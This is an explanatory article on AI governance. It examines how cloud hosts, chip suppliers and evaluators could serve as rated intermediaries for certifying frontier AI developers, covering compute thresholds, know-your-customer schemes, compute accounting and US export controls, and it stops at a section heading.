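# Certifying AI developers through rated intermediaries such as cloud hosts and evaluators

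## What it means to certify a developer through an intermediary

Certification through a rated intermediary is a way of vouching for an AI developer without inspecting it. A public authority, or a large buyer such as a government department, checks an organisation that already deals with the developer: the cloud company that rents it computing power, the supplier of its chips, or the firm that tests its models. The authority licenses or grades that organisation, and the developer counts as certified if enough of its work passes through organisations with good grades. As of October 2026, nobody appears to operate a complete scheme. Its parts exist separately in policy proposals, a few new laws, and pilots that place outside evaluators inside AI companies.

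### From assurance to accreditation

All such arrangements aim to provide assurance, meaning justified confidence, based on evidence someone has checked, that a claim about safety or security is true. A developer's own statement that it has tested a model for dangerous abilities gives little assurance until someone else can examine the evidence for it. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) frames the problem in terms of verifiable claims, which are falsifiable statements that evidence and argument can make more or less likely. It calls for third-party auditing as an alternative to self-assessment, and suggests that precisely measuring the computing power a project uses could also support some claims.

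*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes evaluation, verification and auditing. Evaluation is any activity that measures or characterises the properties of AI systems or of the organisations that run them. Verification confirms whether one specific claim is true, such as a stated figure for training compute. An audit is a systematic examination, by a qualified party, of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, and it can draw on both evaluation and verification. An evaluator that measures how often a public chatbot helps with a cyberattack has therefore evaluated a system without auditing the company, whose staff may be using a more capable and less guarded version internally. The paper grades the depth of audits in four AI Assurance Levels.

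*AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues, 2021) defines certification as the attestation that a product, process, person or organisation meets specified criteria. This definition allows self-certification, which has an obvious conflict of interest. The narrower sense used here requires the attestation to come from a body other than the developer. The paper also distinguishes the certifier, who issues the attestation, from the assessor, who does the checking. In its example, a corporation builds an AI system, a consulting firm assesses it, a government agency certifies it, and consumers rely on the certificate when they buy.

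Accreditation is formal recognition that a certifying body is competent to certify. It covers only the certifier, so an accredited certifier can still have a careless client. California's SB 813 uses the term "independent verification organisation" for an AI auditor that the state has designated as qualified.

The assessor's position matters because much of the relevant evidence is inside the company. Cihon and colleagues distinguish qualities that outsiders can learn through repeated observation, such as bias across many uses, from "Potemkin attributes", which nobody can identify without inside information. Potemkin attributes include a system's security and how extensively the developer tested it before release, which a buyer may not learn even after years of using the product.

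### Regulator, intermediary, target

The idea of regulating through intermediaries is older than AI policy. In *Theorizing Regulatory Intermediaries*, Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal (2017) add a central third party, the intermediary, to the usual picture of a regulator that makes a rule and a target that has to follow it. The intermediary may supply expertise, help put the rule into practice, monitor the target or build trust between the other two. It draws on its own capabilities, authority and legitimacy, as Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal note in *Introducing regulatory intermediaries*, and it may assist the regulator, the target or both.

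Banks and airlines are the familiar examples of businesses that do a regulator's work while still having customers to please. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) point out in *Governing Through the Cloud* that airlines must verify passengers' identities and refuse boarding after specified violations, and that banks must keep records on their customers and act against money laundering.

In the AI version, the target is the developer and the regulator is whichever authority or buyer wants assurance. The first candidate for intermediary is the cloud host, which rents out the computing power a developer uses to train or run its models. Heim and colleagues propose that hosts secure systems, keep records, verify customers' activities and enforce rules. A host can observe the machines without the customer's invitation because it runs them and bills for their use, but it normally cannot see the customer's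 code and data.

A chip supplier is further back in the chain. It is an appealing intermediary because computing power is physical. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that governance proposals treat computing power as detectable, excludable and quantifiable in ways that data and model capabilities are not. A large cluster is hard to hide, a seller can refuse to supply one, and an inspector can count the chips. The paper also cautions that the main policy instruments assume hardware controls are technically feasible without demonstrating it.

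Evaluators provide the most relevant evidence for an authority, because they test the models or examine the developer's safety practices, but their access is the least secure. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) collects earlier findings that developers decide who receives access to their models and in what form, and that researchers who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats. An embedded evaluator, whose staff work inside the developer with access to internal systems, avoids part of this problem, but the developer can still end the arrangement unless a law requires it. A cloud host is hard for the developer to exclude, but it sees mostly computing infrastructure.

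Certification can also involve a chain of intermediaries, as when a rating body grades evaluators, who in turn test developers. Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal discuss such chains of regulatory actors in *Enriching the RIT framework*, where they also stress how, and by whom, intermediaries are selected. The authority does not have to compel anyone. *Two Logics of Indirect Governance* (Abbott, Genschel and colleagues, 2015) contrasts delegation, which scholars usually model as a principal instructing an agent, with "orchestration", in which an authority enlists a willing intermediary to pursue a shared goal. A statutory duty on cloud hosts to report large training runs would fit the delegation model, while a voluntary evaluation programme would fit orchestration. Delegated certification, meaning any certification that rests on an intermediary's checks rather than the authority's own inspection,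 could use either.

### Certified by inspection or by association

Suppose a developer claims that it protects its model weights, the numbers that training produces and that a thief would need to copy the model. In a direct audit, an auditor reads the company's access logs, interviews its staff, tests its defences and reports on the claim. The certificate is then based on findings about the developer itself.

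Suppose the authority examines the developer's cloud host instead. It checks how the host identifies customers and guards its buildings, and whether its past reports were accurate, and gives it a good grade. The authority then certifies the developer because nine-tenths of its training ran on that host's machines. Nobody has examined the developer's own records, so the authority is inferring that the developer is sound because its host is. This inference is weak for the security of model weights. Heim and colleagues warn that a host's protections can be ineffective if the AI company neglects its own.

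Certification by association is harder to distinguish from a direct audit when the intermediary is an evaluator. If an accredited firm audits the developer against a standard and the authority acts on its conclusions, that is a direct audit by a supervised auditor, as with company accounts. The developer is certified by association when it earns its status merely by having used a highly rated evaluator for enough of its models. Brundage and colleagues favour supervised auditing. They want private auditors to examine developers, and an "auditor of auditors" to oversee those firms. It would be modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the US body that registers, inspects and disciplines the firms auditing public companies. Their design would provide a way to rate intermediaries, but a rating would never replace an audit.

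### Counting computation

Any scheme has to settle which developers it applies to and how much of their activity an intermediary has seen. The European Union and California both determine which developers are covered partly by the size of a training run, measured in total floating-point operations (FLOP). A FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer, while the similar abbreviation FLOP/s is a speed. Ten thousand chips that each performed 10^15 operations a second without pause would reach 10^25 FLOP in about twelve days and 10^26 in a little under four months.

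The European Commission's *Article 51* page gives the lower threshold, 10^25 FLOP. Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more compute than that is presumed to have high-impact capabilities, which makes it a model "with systemic risk". The Commission can also designate models on other grounds. Its *Recital 111* page says the count includes activities meant to improve the model before deployment, such as pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data, and describes the threshold as an initial one. In guidance online in March 2025, the Commission put the cost of a training run of that size in the tens of millions and said the models with systemic risk came from a handful of companies.

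California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, has a compute threshold ten times higher. It defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, including those used in later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications (Orrick, *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2025). The statute also has a separate category for "large frontier developers", which have annual gross revenues above $500 million (Future of Privacy Forum, *California's SB 53*).

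These thresholds select developers for attention based on size, which is a proxy for capability. They do not measure whether a developer behaves well. Brundage and colleagues instead define the frontier by capability, as systems no more than a year behind the state of the art, because they consider capability more directly related to risk. Computation is more practical to use, because a cloud host can estimate it from records it already keeps for billing.

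That advantage depends on the developer renting its computing capacity. Many developers rent from large providers because building a data centre costs a great deal up front, but some own their machines. In 2024, Heim and colleagues cited Google as a company that builds AI data centres for its own products, and described OpenAI and Anthropic as financially tied to their hosts, Microsoft and Amazon. When the host and the developer are one company, the three-party model has no separate intermediary. Heim and colleagues would not exempt such companies. They see unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting in these cases, and call for additional outside scrutiny.

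### Why anyone would delegate

The usual case for delegation starts from governments' limited capacity. Brundage and colleagues argue that most governments struggle to recruit and keep specialists, adapt to new model designs and match the private sector's pace, and that audits require sustained access to confidential material. Evidence from outside the leading AI powers is consistent with this. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) counts 144 bodies with a role in governing general-purpose AI, of which nine are dedicated AI regulators. Of the seventeen jurisdictions with provisions on evaluation, eleven rely mainly on self-assessment.

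Delegation also saves an authority effort, though this is a weaker reason for it than intermediaries' skill and access. Heim and colleagues note that each large host typically serves several AI firms and can identify the customers that matter by how much computing power they use, so an authority can reach many developers by supervising a few hosts. But banks are useful intermediaries because they have millions of customers, whereas an authority could visit the Commission's "handful of companies" one by one.

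*Beyond Training* (2026) surveys proposals to govern AI through compute providers and other intermediaries, and concludes that the approach is necessary but insufficient. One difficulty is that anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so its use no longer passes through a small number of cloud hosts.

Lawmakers have not combined the parts. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, legislators narrowed SB 53 by dropping a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. Describing the situation in December 2025, Brundage and colleagues wrote that frontier auditing as they define it "does not yet exist", although they counted a few third-party reviews as early examples of its lowest level. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) compared existing governance instruments and found none that combined a governance baseline, independently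 verified evidence of good outcomes and a signal to the market. It is an advocacy paper that set a demanding test and did not look specifically for rated intermediaries, but its result is consistent with the other evidence that the parts remain unconnected.

### The argument in five premises

Put together, the case for certifying a developer through rated intermediaries needs five things to be true.

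1. **The intermediary can see what matters.** Its ordinary work, or access that it has secured, must expose the facts on which the developer's safety or security depends.
2. **It reports truthfully.** It must pass on bad news about a customer whose business it may want to keep.
3. **Ratings separate good intermediaries from bad.** A grade has to track competence, independence and past performance, or a lax intermediary will earn the same trust as a strict one.
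4. **Rated intermediaries cover enough of the developer's activity.** The measure is the coverage share, the fraction of relevant activity that passes through them. A high share can still leave a good deal unseen: a developer that uses 10^26 FLOP and passes 80 per cent of it through rated hosts has 2 × 10^25 left over, twice the EU threshold.
5. **The certificate has consequences.** Buyers, insurers or authorities must treat certified and uncertified developers differently, since otherwise a developer has little reason to seek the certificate or to fear losing it.

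The first four premises concern whether the certificate is accurate, and the fifth concerns whether it changes anything. Cihon and colleagues name two ways in which certification fails. In "symbol-substance decoupling", the certificate misdescribes what it certifies, as when a host conceals a customer's violation. In "means-ends decoupling", the developer meets the criteria but the certificate doesn't serve its purpose, as when a developer does run nine-tenths of its training on well-guarded machines but still releases a dangerous model. Delegated certification seems especially prone to this second failure, because an intermediary's criteria tend to depend on what it can observe.

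The five premises must also all be true together. If each had a 90 per cent chance of holding, independently of the rest, all five would hold about 59 per cent of the time. Independence is doubtful, though, because a host that owns a stake in its customer has a motive both to report less and to look less closely. That single conflict of interest can undermine the first two premises at once.

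## What a cloud host can observe and attest

A cloud host's records can show who rented how many chips, for how long, and roughly how much computation those chips could have performed. The host knows fairly little about what customers do with the chips, and its records cannot show that the resulting model is safe. How useful the records are for certification therefore depends on how much an authority can infer about a developer from the size and pattern of its computing.

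### Securing, recording, verifying and enforcing

Security is the first of four roles that Heim and colleagues propose for hosts. A host normally guards its buildings, updates the low-level software on its hardware, runs firewalls and keeps its customers' work apart. The customer controls its own staff's access and protects the data that its programs produce. Heim and colleagues expect this division of labour to stop most opportunistic attackers, but not well-resourced experts such as state-backed hacking groups. A host can attest only to the security measures it handles itself. It cannot see whether a developer's employee can copy the model weights from an internal folder.

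Record keeping requires the least from a host, because hosts already collect data on customers and usage for billing, fraud detection and maintenance. These records can link an account to a legal entity, and investigators could use them after an accident to trace who developed the system involved.

To verify a customer's activity, the host uses those records to confirm the customer's identity, work out what type of job is running (workload classification), or estimate how many operations the job has used (compute accounting). Heim and colleagues consider all three feasible, or probably feasible, for very large jobs. In one of their examples, a developer says it trained several small models rather than one large one, which might put it under lighter rules, and the host checks whether the usage fits that account. They also discuss "detailed workload verification", which would confirm that a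 developer used a particular dataset or ran a particular safety evaluation. Hosts cannot currently do this without reading the customer's code or data. This is a serious gap for certification because an authority would especially want these facts confirmed.

Enforcement means restricting a customer's access to computing power. Hosts control their machines both physically and through management software, so they can suspend an account or limit its resources. They cannot yet identify a prohibited model among the other programs in an account, because that would also require seeing the code.

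These judgements date from early 2024 and draw on interviews with hosts, published privacy policies and earlier research, not on a trial in which a host performed the roles for a regulator.

### Know your customer

Identity checks have the most detailed plan. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, adapted theirs from banking, where "know your customer" rules oblige a bank to establish who its clients are and report suspicious activity. Under their proposal, the US government would set a threshold in total operations and review it regularly with industry. A new unit in the Department of Commerce would run the scheme and penalise hosts that ignored it. The government would also seek matching rules abroad, because a purely American scheme could drive customers to hosts elsewhere. A host would then proceed roughly as follows:

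1. It tracks each customer's chip-hours and converts them into total operations.
2. It sets internal warnings for customers approaching the threshold, for example at 50 and 80 per cent.
3. It identifies the company from proof of incorporation, a registered address and a list of directors. It also identifies key staff and the beneficial owners, meaning anyone who holds at least 25 per cent of the company or exercises substantial control over it.
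4. It checks these details against government registries and asks what the customer wants the computing power for, including whether the customer is subletting it.
5. It compares the customer with a high-risk profile supplied by the government and reports any match. Warning signs include a place on a sanctions list, unexplained funding, or a request for far more computing power than current leading models need.
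6. It watches for changes, keeps the records, and ends access if the customer reaches the threshold without having completed the checks.

Egan and Heim expect few surprises in practice, because orders of this size usually involve negotiation with a sales team, and they predict that most customers will fall either far below the threshold or well above it. The fourth step is the weakest. A host can collect a statement of purpose but, as Egan and Heim acknowledge, may struggle to verify it.

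Banking history suggests that a legal duty alone does not make intermediaries check their customers closely. According to Egan and Heim, US regulators did not enforce reporting under the Bank Secrecy Act from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. Reports rose sharply after a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985, but so did evasion, as customers split their transactions to stay below the $10,000 reporting threshold. An AI scheme would cover far fewer customers, so it should be easier to supervise and much cheaper than financial compliance, which cost US institutions an estimated $40.7 billion in 2022. However, even a perfect identity check would only identify which company the authority should question.

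The United States came close to adopting part of this plan. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, directed the Commerce Department to require hosts to report foreign customers who trained models with more than 10^26 operations. In January 2024 the department proposed rules under which US hosts and their foreign resellers would run customer identification programmes. These would have covered all foreign customers, however little computing they used. Heim and colleagues note that critics thought such broad coverage would be ineffective against cyber threats and would harm privacy and competitiveness. The hosts' duties did not cover American developers. The order required those developers to report their own large training runs but did not assign anyone to check the reports against a host's records, so the rule would have contributed very little to certifying OpenAI or Anthropic.

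President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, which removed the legal basis for requiring reports of training runs. The proposed identification requirement also rested on an order he issued in 2021 on malicious cyber activity. The proposal's status in late 2026 is unclear, so a certifier can't safely assume that US hosts are legally required to identify these customers.

European law leaves a similar gap. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study by outside experts for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, found it unclear whether the AI Act gives regulators the authority to obtain hosts' data or impose customer checks. It also cites an estimate that about 75 per cent of data centres are outside Europe. One option it raises is for a developer to ask its host for usage data as proof of compliance, which the host would be free to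 refuse. This is closer to certification than the American rule was, because the developer would seek the evidence for its own benefit.

### What the records contain

Heim and colleagues list the information available to hosts and how easily a customer could distort it. The table condenses their inventory.

| Information | What it can establish | How a customer could distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity: names, payment details, internet addresses | Who is renting the machines | Customers can fake much of it |
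| Billing: type and number of chips, hours of use | An upper limit on computation | Very difficult or impossible |
| Cluster readings: power use, network traffic between machines | Whether the job resembles training; roughly how much work it did | By changing the job, probably at a cost in efficiency |
| Chip readings: use of processor cores and memory | A closer estimate of the operations performed | By changing the job, probably at a cost in efficiency; only some hosts collect these readings |
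| Code, data and training settings | What the developer trained, and how | Hosts normally cannot inspect or retain this information |

How dangerous a model is depends almost entirely on the contents of the last row, or on matters outside the data centre. The host does not see what the model learned from, how it answers a request for help with a weapon, or managers' decision to release it despite a poor test result. A short training run that strengthens a model's refusals could produce much the same power and network readings as one that removes them.

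A careful host could therefore attest that a named company, whose owners it had verified, had access to 20,000 chips of a certain type for 60 days, that those chips could have performed at most a stated number of operations, and that their activity was consistent with training. The host would need more than billing records to support the last two claims.

### Recognising a training run

In 2024, Heim and colleagues expected a frontier training run to be recognisable because it would occupy tens of thousands of chips, use them at a fairly constant rate, produce regular patterns of communication between machines, and exchange little data with the internet. They proposed that a host first list the few hardware configurations capable of such a run. The host would then collect labelled examples of jobs on those machines, use them to set thresholds or train a classifier, and compare the resulting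 classifications with what each customer had declared. A person would investigate uncertain cases.

The tests they cite are encouraging but small. Tang and colleagues published the MIT Supercloud Dataset in 2022, with technical readings from more than 3,000 jobs that used AI chips. Weiss and colleagues trained classifiers on it that distinguished ten types of model architecture with 95 per cent accuracy. Other researchers obtained similar accuracy on other high-performance computing jobs, some using only power consumption.

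In these experiments, researchers tested whether they could tell one architecture from another, whereas a certifier would need to tell a reportable training run from a large deployment. The researchers also created most of the labelled examples by running the jobs themselves on a small range of hardware, so their data were tidier than a commercial host's and included few surprises.

Even 95 per cent accuracy might be too low. Suppose a host has 1,000 large jobs, ten of which are reportable training runs, and its classifier is right 95 per cent of the time about each kind. It would flag nine or ten of the reportable runs and about 50 other jobs, so roughly five flags in six would be false. Heim and colleagues worry about the consequences of reporting an innocent customer to a regulator, so they want a human to follow up. That seems manageable for 60 flags, if the customers cooperate.

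A customer could disguise a training run by using unusual number formats, generating misleading network traffic, or choosing a less efficient training method. All of these waste computing power, and Heim and colleagues suggest that the waste might deter evasion when a run costs tens of millions of dollars. But the added cost might not deter a company facing a long delay or a ban. Egan and Heim cite an estimate of $50 million for training GPT-4, and a disguise that added a tenth to the computing bill for a run of that price would cost $5 million.

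Changes in training methods have also made training harder to recognise. Erben and colleagues point out that some newer methods rely heavily on inference (running a model to produce answers) during training. A model may generate many attempts at a problem and learn from the successful ones. They cite an estimate that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used about 20 per cent of the computing budget for its R1 model after the initial training phase, to improve reasoning. A classifier built to recognise steady training and inference as separate phases could misread such a job, so hosts would need to retrain their classifiers as methods change.

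### Counting the operations

Compute accounting avoids part of this problem. If all the chips a customer rented could not have reached a threshold between them, then no single job on those chips reached it either, whatever the job was. The basic calculation multiplies four quantities:

operations = number of chips × peak speed per chip × time in seconds × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of their theoretical peak speed that the chips actually achieve. It falls well short of 100 per cent because they spend time waiting for data or for earlier calculations to finish. For 20,000 chips with a peak of 10^15 operations a second, running for 60 days at 40 per cent utilisation, the result is:

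20,000 × 10^15 × 5,184,000 × 0.4 ≈ 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP

At that rate the cluster adds about 6.9 × 10^23 FLOP a day. If Egan and Heim's 50 per cent warning were applied to the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP, it would come after about a week, and the customer would cross the threshold a week later. That leaves little time to investigate a foreign company's owners, so the host would do better to complete the checks when it takes the order.

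The host knows the number of chips and the hours used from its bills, but utilisation is harder to determine. Erben and colleagues give 20 to 60 per cent as the usual range for training language models, and estimates of total compute vary by a factor of three across that range. The next table shows total compute for 60-day runs, in units of 10^25 FLOP.

| Chips and peak speed | 20% utilisation | 40% utilisation | 60% utilisation |
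|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 at 10^15 per second | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| 20,000 at 10^15 per second | 2.1 | 4.1 | 6.2 |
| 20,000 at 2 × 10^15 per second | 4.1 | 8.3 | 12.4 |

The run on 20,000 chips is above the EU threshold at every utilisation in the range, so an error in the utilisation estimate makes no legal difference. The run on 5,000 chips crosses the 10^25 threshold at a utilisation of about 38.6 per cent, so a host that assumed 35 per cent would place the developer below the threshold and one that assumed 40 per cent would place it above.

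The third row shows a less obvious source of error, the number format a customer used, which does not appear on the bill. Chips typically work about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on the 16-bit numbers that have been standard in training. If the 20,000 chips ran in the faster format and still achieved 60 per cent of their peak, the total would be 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, which also exceeds California's threshold. Where a machine handles several formats at once, Erben and colleagues recommend assuming the smallest and fastest, and accept that this may overstate the total.

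A host can replace some of these assumptions with measurements. Chips contain counters that record how many instructions they have executed, and the flow of data through memory gives another estimate of the work done. How much a host can measure depends on the type of rental. Some customers rent "bare metal" machines and run all the software themselves, so the host can probably measure only network traffic and power consumption. Power consumption is an imperfect guide because it does not rise in proportion to the work done.

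Developers can also estimate the total from the model's design. Training a standard language model takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters in use at each step and D is the number of tokens, or fragments of text, in the training data. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, and calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. When Erben and colleagues applied this formula to Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, it gave 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, about 6 per cent less than a detailed calculation.

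The host holds the hardware figures and the developer holds the model's design, so estimating compute from each provides a useful cross-check. Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 models whose developers had disclosed enough information, and found that the estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. They cite earlier work that put the maximum difference at a factor of about two. They would treat a gap of more than a factor of ten as evidence that a developer had broken the reporting rules. A dishonest developer could therefore understate its compute considerably without reaching that threshold. For example, if it used 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP and declared 0.9 × 10^25, the discrepancy would look like ordinary measurement error.

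Near a threshold, the choice of average can determine whether a rule applies. Erben and colleagues suggest taking the harmonic mean of the two estimates, which gives more weight to the lower one. If the hardware method gives 1.4 × 10^25 and the design method 0.7 × 10^25, the harmonic mean is 0.93 × 10^25, below the threshold for the EU's presumption of systemic risk, while the ordinary average is 1.05 × 10^25, above it.

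The last difficulty is deciding which operations belong to the model, which better counters would not solve. Egan and Heim estimate that the total used in development could be two to four times the amount used for the training run itself, because developers experiment and refine. If the 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP in the example covered all of a customer's work, the run itself might have used as little as 1.0 × 10^25. The EU's recital counts the generation of synthetic training data, while Erben and colleagues recommend leaving it out when other models could reuse the data. A host cannot separate the two uses from its hardware readings.

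So a host can give a reliable upper limit and a reasonable estimate. These are good enough to identify the largest developers, who will usually exceed a threshold by a wide margin, but they are poor evidence about a developer close to it.

### Self-hosting, split runs and rival hosts

A developer with its own data centre has no separate host to record how much computing it uses, and no rental bill that would show it. Erben and colleagues mention the cluster in Memphis where xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had installed 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips by July 2024. At 10^15 operations a second per chip and 40 per cent utilisation, a cluster of that size passes 10^25 FLOP in about three days.

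Heim and colleagues would apply a host's duties to such a company, but the developer would then only be reporting on itself. For outside scrutiny, they suggest whistleblower schemes, closer supervision like that used in finance and, if necessary, direct inspection. Erben and colleagues add that an authority could maintain a database of large clusters and estimate usage from energy consumption. These measures may well work, but they return the job of checking to the authority, which the intermediary was partly meant to relieve of that work.

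A developer could also split a run between hosts by starting training on one company's machines, saving the partly trained model and continuing on another's. Each host would then have accurate records of only its part. Heim and colleagues think a single host could detect a run spread over its own sites fairly easily, but several hosts would have to combine their information. They also recommend recording how fast a customer could compute as well as the total computation it has used, because a customer with an enormous cluster for a short period may be doing one stage of a longer job.

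One argument for why splitting a training run between hosts may be rare is that each new generation of models tends to need about ten times as much computation as the last. If the threshold is just above current models, a developer of the next generation would need more than ten suitable hosts to stay below it at each, and few companies can supply machines on that scale. This is convincing for developers at the frontier, but much weaker for a developer slightly over the threshold, who could divide a run of 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP between two hosts and stay below the EU threshold at both. More simply, a developer that wants a certificate could send its routine work through a highly rated host and its most sensitive run somewhere else.

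Hosts could catch more split runs by comparing customer lists. In *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, a comment to the US export-control agency, Heim and Egan (2023) proposed that hosts share information about customers near the threshold. They suggested private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the names on both their lists without revealing the rest. They also proposed collecting figures every six months on how much computing power customers in each region were renting, since a sudden rise in medium-sized orders could indicate splitting. US competition law may restrict such exchanges between rivals, although Egan and Heim note that US authorities have accepted well-designed sharing of information about cybersecurity threats. The comparison would still miss a customer that rents through two shell companies unless both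 hosts had traced the real owner.

Some hosts also compete with their customers. Google, for example, develops its own models and has supplied computing power to Anthropic. A financially linked host might collude with its customer, but a rival host might treat the customer's ambiguous readings as suspicious while giving its own teams the benefit of the doubt. It could also learn from the size and timing of a training run when a competitor's new model was likely to appear. Heim and colleagues call for rules that keep hosts sufficiently independent of their customers, and point to industries that restrict how the owner of a platform may trade on it. One safeguard would be to separate the staff who handle reports from those who develop or sell models.

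### The confidentiality objection

Cloud customers pay partly for privacy, and a developer may object that an attestation scheme would have its supplier inform on it. The objection is fairly weak for billing data, which the host already has, and Egan and Heim designed their scheme so that it would not require reading code or data. Heim and colleagues suggest that hosts could keep most records to themselves and report only when they had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. The scheme would also concern a small number of large companies, whereas data-protection laws such as the EU's mainly protect individuals.

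The objection is stronger for detailed chip readings. Heim and colleagues accept that analysing some of this technical data could expose details of a customer's data. A certifier must therefore choose between a coarse attestation that exposes little about the developer and a more informative one that creates a new store of commercial secrets.

Confidential computing might ease that choice. Many modern processors, including Nvidia's H100, have a "trusted execution environment", a protected area that keeps a customer's code and data out of the host's reach. The customer decides what to disclose, and outsiders can use the hardware to check that the disclosure is genuine. A developer could run an agreed safety evaluation there and share the result, with proof that the stated program produced it, while keeping its model weights secret. In 2024 Heim and colleagues described these techniques as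 not yet fully validated in commercial use. Even if the techniques worked, they would cover only the model the developer chose to present, and someone would still have to decide whether the evaluation was a good one.

Foreign developers also worry that governments can compel hosts to hand over the data they hold. Heim and colleagues report that in 2022 the US government used surveillance powers to order Microsoft to give it access to at least 42,000 accounts, and that Chinese law requires companies to assist the country's intelligence services on request. Technical protection helps here too, because a host cannot surrender data it cannot read. For the records a host does hold, Heim and colleagues suggest agreements between allied countries under which the host would report to the customer's government instead of its own.

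## What a chip supplier can attest

A chip supplier has less contact with a developer than a cloud host does, but it can also report on developers that own their machines, such as xAI. Suppliers include chip makers such as Nvidia and AMD, and firms such as Super Micro that build chips into complete servers. A supplier might certify who bought its hardware, where the hardware is, or what it is computing. It has good evidence about the buyer, less complete evidence about the location, and almost none about what the hardware is computing, which matters most for safety.

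### Who bought the chips

A supplier's invoices show how many chips of each type it delivered, and to which company. For American chips going abroad, export law requires further checks on who will use them. The main rule is *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export-control agency. It took effect on 19 November 2026 and responds to a gap in earlier controls, under which Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced chips but could rent time on them in other countries.

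A seller now needs a licence if it knows that a foreign data centre provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies that have their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance" (TPP). A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (The National Law Review, 2026) calculates that 758 of Nvidia's H100 chips exceed the limit. Working on 16-bit numbers at 40 per cent utilisation, those chips would take more than a year to reach the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP, so the rule covers customers far smaller than a frontier developer.

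The seller cannot protect itself by not asking questions. BIS expects it to obtain information about the data centre's customer checks, including whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. If the data centre will not or cannot answer, the law presumes that the seller knows of a prohibited use unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping. This is already a form of delegated checking, in which BIS relies on the seller, and the seller relies on the data centre to screen its customers.

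However, the rule would contribute little to a developer's certificate. The screening concerns ownership and nationality, so a tenant can pass it without having tested a model. The National Law Review also points out that chips installed in an American data centre have not left the country, so the rule doesn't cover computing rented there.

Its legal basis is uncertain too. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) cites earlier BIS guidance that export rules did not cover the service of providing computing capacity. It also notes that BIS had supported a bill to extend its powers, but that Congress has not passed it.

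Resale is a more basic problem, because an accurate invoice identifies only the first buyer. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, the researcher Erich Grunewald describes the usual smuggling route, in which a shell company or distributor in a country such as Malaysia imports the chips legally, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears. The article cites a Financial Times investigation that found $1 billion of Nvidia chips had reached China in three months, although Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had said there was no evidence of diversion. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* reports an allegation that Huawei used front companies to obtain more than 2 million chips from the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC.

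A company that supplies servers can itself be suspected of diverting chips. In March 2026, US prosecutors indicted a co-founder of the server company Super Micro for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). A chip maker that sells through server companies relies on their records to identify the final customer, so a certifier would depend on both the chip maker and the server companies.

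### Approving the recipient or the shipment

Under the US Validated End User (VEU) programme, the authority does more of the checking. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) approves a foreign company as a recipient, and American exporters can then send it specified items without applying for individual licences (Export Compliance Daily, 2024). BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) extended the programme to data centres.

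An approved data centre resembles a rated intermediary, since several suppliers can rely on one official judgement about it. This lets the authority examine a few recipients thoroughly, but a mistake then affects every later shipment. As a safeguard, the authority can withdraw its approval. *U.S. Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing Items, Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (Friedman and O'Casey, 2024) reports that BIS removed three entities from the wider VEU programme in December 2024.

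The version for data centres lasted about two years. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) and Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) say that the November rule abolished both it and the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from January 2025 that BIS never enforced. Recipient approval survives in places. For example, Holland & Knight notes that exports to the United Arab Emirates now need a licence unless the transaction involves only preapproved entities.

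A separate rule from January 2026 lets BIS consider, case by case, licences to export Nvidia's H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips to China. It requires a qualified third-party laboratory to review every shipment before it leaves the United States, and it caps shipments of a product to China and Macau at half the volume sold to customers for use in the United States (Federal Register, 2026). The recipient must also screen its customers to prevent unauthorised remote access. According to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, the applicant must describe those screening procedures to BIS and list any intended remote users from certain countries.

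The laboratory is the only independent tester in any of these export rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says the laboratory verifies the product's performance and security, which should reveal a chip faster than the licence allows. But the laboratory tests the chip before the customer has used it, and BIS still depends on the buyer's own procedures for information about the users. The rule may also apply to few sales now. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Nvidia has stopped selling H200s to China.

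### Where the chips are

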